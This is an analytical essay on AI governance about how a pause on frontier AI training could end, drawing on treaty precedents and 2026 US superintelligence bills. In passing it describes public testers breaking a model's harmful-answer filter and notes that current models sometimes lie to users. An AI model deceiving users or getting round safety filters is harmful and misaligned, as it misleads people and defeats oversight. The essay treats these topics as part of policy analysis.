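The closest precedent for a pause with an end date is the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. It limited the size and guns of warships, and its members agreed to build almost no new battleships for ten years, a period they later extended to the end of 1936. After that date any member could end the treaty by giving two years' notice, without a reason. Japan gave notice in December 1934, at the earliest useful moment, and the treaty ended two years later. (Finke's appendix gives its minimum duration as about 14 years, which is right, but later calls it a 24-year period.)

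Finke worries that if developers expect a time limit to pass without renewal, they will spend the last years preparing to race. Japan did this with the battleship Yamato, which was almost twice the naval treaty's maximum size. Designers were working on the ship before the treaty expired, and builders began construction in November 1937. While the treaty lasted, countries also competed by building cruisers, whose total number it didn't limit, much as AI developers under a compute cap would turn to better algorithms. Still, the treaty held back battleship construction for about 14 years, nearly three times as long as Finke's first stage.

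START, the 1991 treaty that reduced American and Soviet nuclear weapons, had a 15-year term, with possible five-year extensions and withdrawal at six months' notice. Its successor, New START, had a ten-year term, which the United States and Russia extended by five years days before it was due to expire in 2021. Russia later suspended its participation, and the treaty has now lapsed, though both countries still have thousands of nuclear weapons. The main risk of a fixed time limit is that it can expire while the danger remains, and Finke's seven-year maximum would carry the same risk.

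A fixed-term treaty can also become permanent, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty did in 1995, when its members extended its initial 25-year term indefinitely. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 had unlimited duration, but the United States withdrew from it in 2002. In these few cases, the stated duration mattered less than whether the strongest members still wanted the treaty.

Finke models his two stages on the ozone agreements. Countries committed to research in the Vienna Convention of 1985, before they were certain enough to restrict anything, and agreed on binding limits two years later in the Montreal Protocol. No country has withdrawn from either. Because AI moves far faster than ozone depletion, Finke would impose the restrictions at once and leave only the conditions for relaxing them until later.

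The Montreal Protocol is also a good precedent for who decides. Panels of scientists regularly assess the ozone layer and the available substitutes. Member countries can then tighten the limits on chemicals the protocol already covers by a two-thirds vote, which binds all of them. An AI agreement could copy this, so that no single country could block a lower cap. But the protocol's procedures have been tested much more on tightening limits than on lifting them. Industry found substitutes for the banned chemicals, so few people want them back, whereas AI companies would press to resume frontier training from the first day of a pause. Scientists can also measure ozone directly, but nobody has a comparable measure of how safe a future AI system would be.

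### Fitting the condition to the forecast

If the danger is known, the pause can end once a list of conditions is met. Suppose governments stopped training because the next models could help amateurs make biological weapons. They could let developers resume once safeguards reliably blocked that help and the models were secure against theft.

Even then, the tests have to be hard to pass. Finke describes trials of a filter meant to stop a model from giving harmful answers. Over about 3,000 hours, no paid tester got harmful answers to all ten test questions, though testers succeeded on many individual ones. When the developers opened the test to the public, several people got harmful answers to all ten within five days. A checklist that required 3,000 hours of testing without anyone succeeding on all ten would have let developers resume too early. Inspectors should keep testing after they lift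 a restriction, and they should be able to reimpose it.

If the concern is recursive self-improvement, inspectors would need evidence that the feedback loop is contained. They could stop a company from adding chips or staff for several months and measure its rate of progress, because a loop that can't sustain itself slows down without those additions. A slowdown would be good evidence that the loop wasn't self-sustaining, though only for the models the company was using at the time. An acceleration would mean that the test had allowed a dangerous process to run, so inspectors would need authority to stop it quickly.

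If dangerous capability comes as a surprise, no checklist is complete and there may be no known process to contain. The absence of incidents isn't much help. Five years without an AI catastrophe would rule out only an annual probability above 45%, at the usual 95% confidence level, and would be evidence about models below the cap, not the stronger ones that developers wanted to train. Smaller incidents are so common that a condition of zero incidents would never be met. Finke cites a database that lists 370 incidents in 2025, 211 of them attributed to malicious actors.

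The remaining options are to end the pause on a fixed date or when somebody judges that it should end. A date is easier to agree on, but when it arrives people may know no more than they did at the start. Judgement can take account of whatever they have learned, including an alignment method that seems to work at every level of capability. Raising the compute cap in small steps would provide some of the evidence that Ball fears nobody could gather. If each step tripled the cap, developers would need seven steps to get from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP, and could test their alignment methods at each one. This would work well if problems grew gradually and people could recover from them, but someone who expects an abrupt and fatal jump would have no reason to consider any of the steps safe.

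Before a pause ends, according to Finke, Scher and colleagues at MIRI want a settled consensus that methods for aligning superintelligence work, strong controls on the misuse and spread of AI, and a cautious development project under global monitoring. Inspectors could check the controls against known kinds of misuse. A single monitored project would help contain a feedback loop, because its managers could slow down without a rival overtaking them. The consensus on alignment has to cover every problem nobody has foreseen, and for that the draft relies on expert judgement, as the Statement does.

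These conditions fit Scher and colleagues' mixed forecast well, but they would be hard to meet. Finke thinks countries may be reluctant to create a global project that could become more powerful than any of them. If the project had to include a particular country, that country could keep the halt in force by refusing to join. Because the United States and China would each hold a veto, the halt would in practice end only when both governments were satisfied, whatever most scientists thought.

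### Permanent bans

Some people reject any conditions for lifting a prohibition. According to Finke, Anthony Aguirre, the Future of Life Institute's executive director, believes that nobody should ever develop certain levels of AI capability. Aguirre also promoted the Statement, which sets two conditions for lifting a prohibition. These positions are consistent if he regards the Statement as a minimum that many more people will sign.

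Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the members of a treaty without a termination clause can still end it if they all consent. One member may also be able to leave after a fundamental and unforeseen change of circumstances, and Finke thinks an outsider with a realistic chance of overtaking the members might count as such a change. So if the treaty doesn't set a condition for lifting the ban, ending it would require unanimity or a legal dispute.

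In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause other advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had issued safety rules, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Companies would then have to submit their plans before development and get approval before public deployment. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) describes the bill as unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress, though several employees of leading AI companies endorsed it.

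The bill's sponsors, Sanders and Casar, have described the banned systems in different ways. Their one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, includes AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks". Some people would argue that existing models already meet that description. Their announcement of the bill, published in the Orlando Advocate as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, sets a higher bar by requiring that AI exceed human performance across most domains. Both versions also cover AI able to disempower humanity, regardless of how it performs elsewhere.

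The bill would also ban "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which Roll Call describes as including the ability to deceive people, to modify its own functions, or to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Scher and colleagues note that current models sometimes lie to their users, so a strict reading of the deception criterion could ban systems already in use. Casar also wants to halt AI that develops new AI in place of human developers. This measure addresses one way capabilities could increase suddenly, and it doesn't require knowing how close superintelligence is.

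None of the three kinds of forecast justifies a permanent ban. Developers may one day control a known danger or contain a feedback loop, and uncertainty about the danger level favours caution only while the uncertainty lasts. To justify a permanent ban, one must also believe that nobody will ever make superintelligence safe enough, or that people shouldn't build it even if it is safe. One of the bill's supporters, the Google DeepMind engineer Swante Scholz, made the weaker claim that a ban would be a positive change "for the foreseeable future". That supports a halt with no end date, which Congress could review as the evidence changed.

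In American law the difference is smaller than it sounds, because any Congress can repeal an earlier one's act. Sanders's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), introduced in March, would explicitly leave the decision to end its moratorium to elected legislators. According to the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*, construction could resume only after Congress passed comprehensive AI legislation that "expressly terminates the moratorium".

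Sanders and Casar's September bill has a looser condition, under which the pause would end once the new department was running and had set clear rules and procedures for reviewing models. That condition is easy to verify, but it concerns the regulator's readiness, so the pause could end without any progress in alignment. Much would depend on who ran the department. Trump opposes broad restrictions and describes AI as a race that the United States must win. A secretary who shared his view could issue weak rules quickly and end the pause within months, while one who shared Sanders's view could take years.
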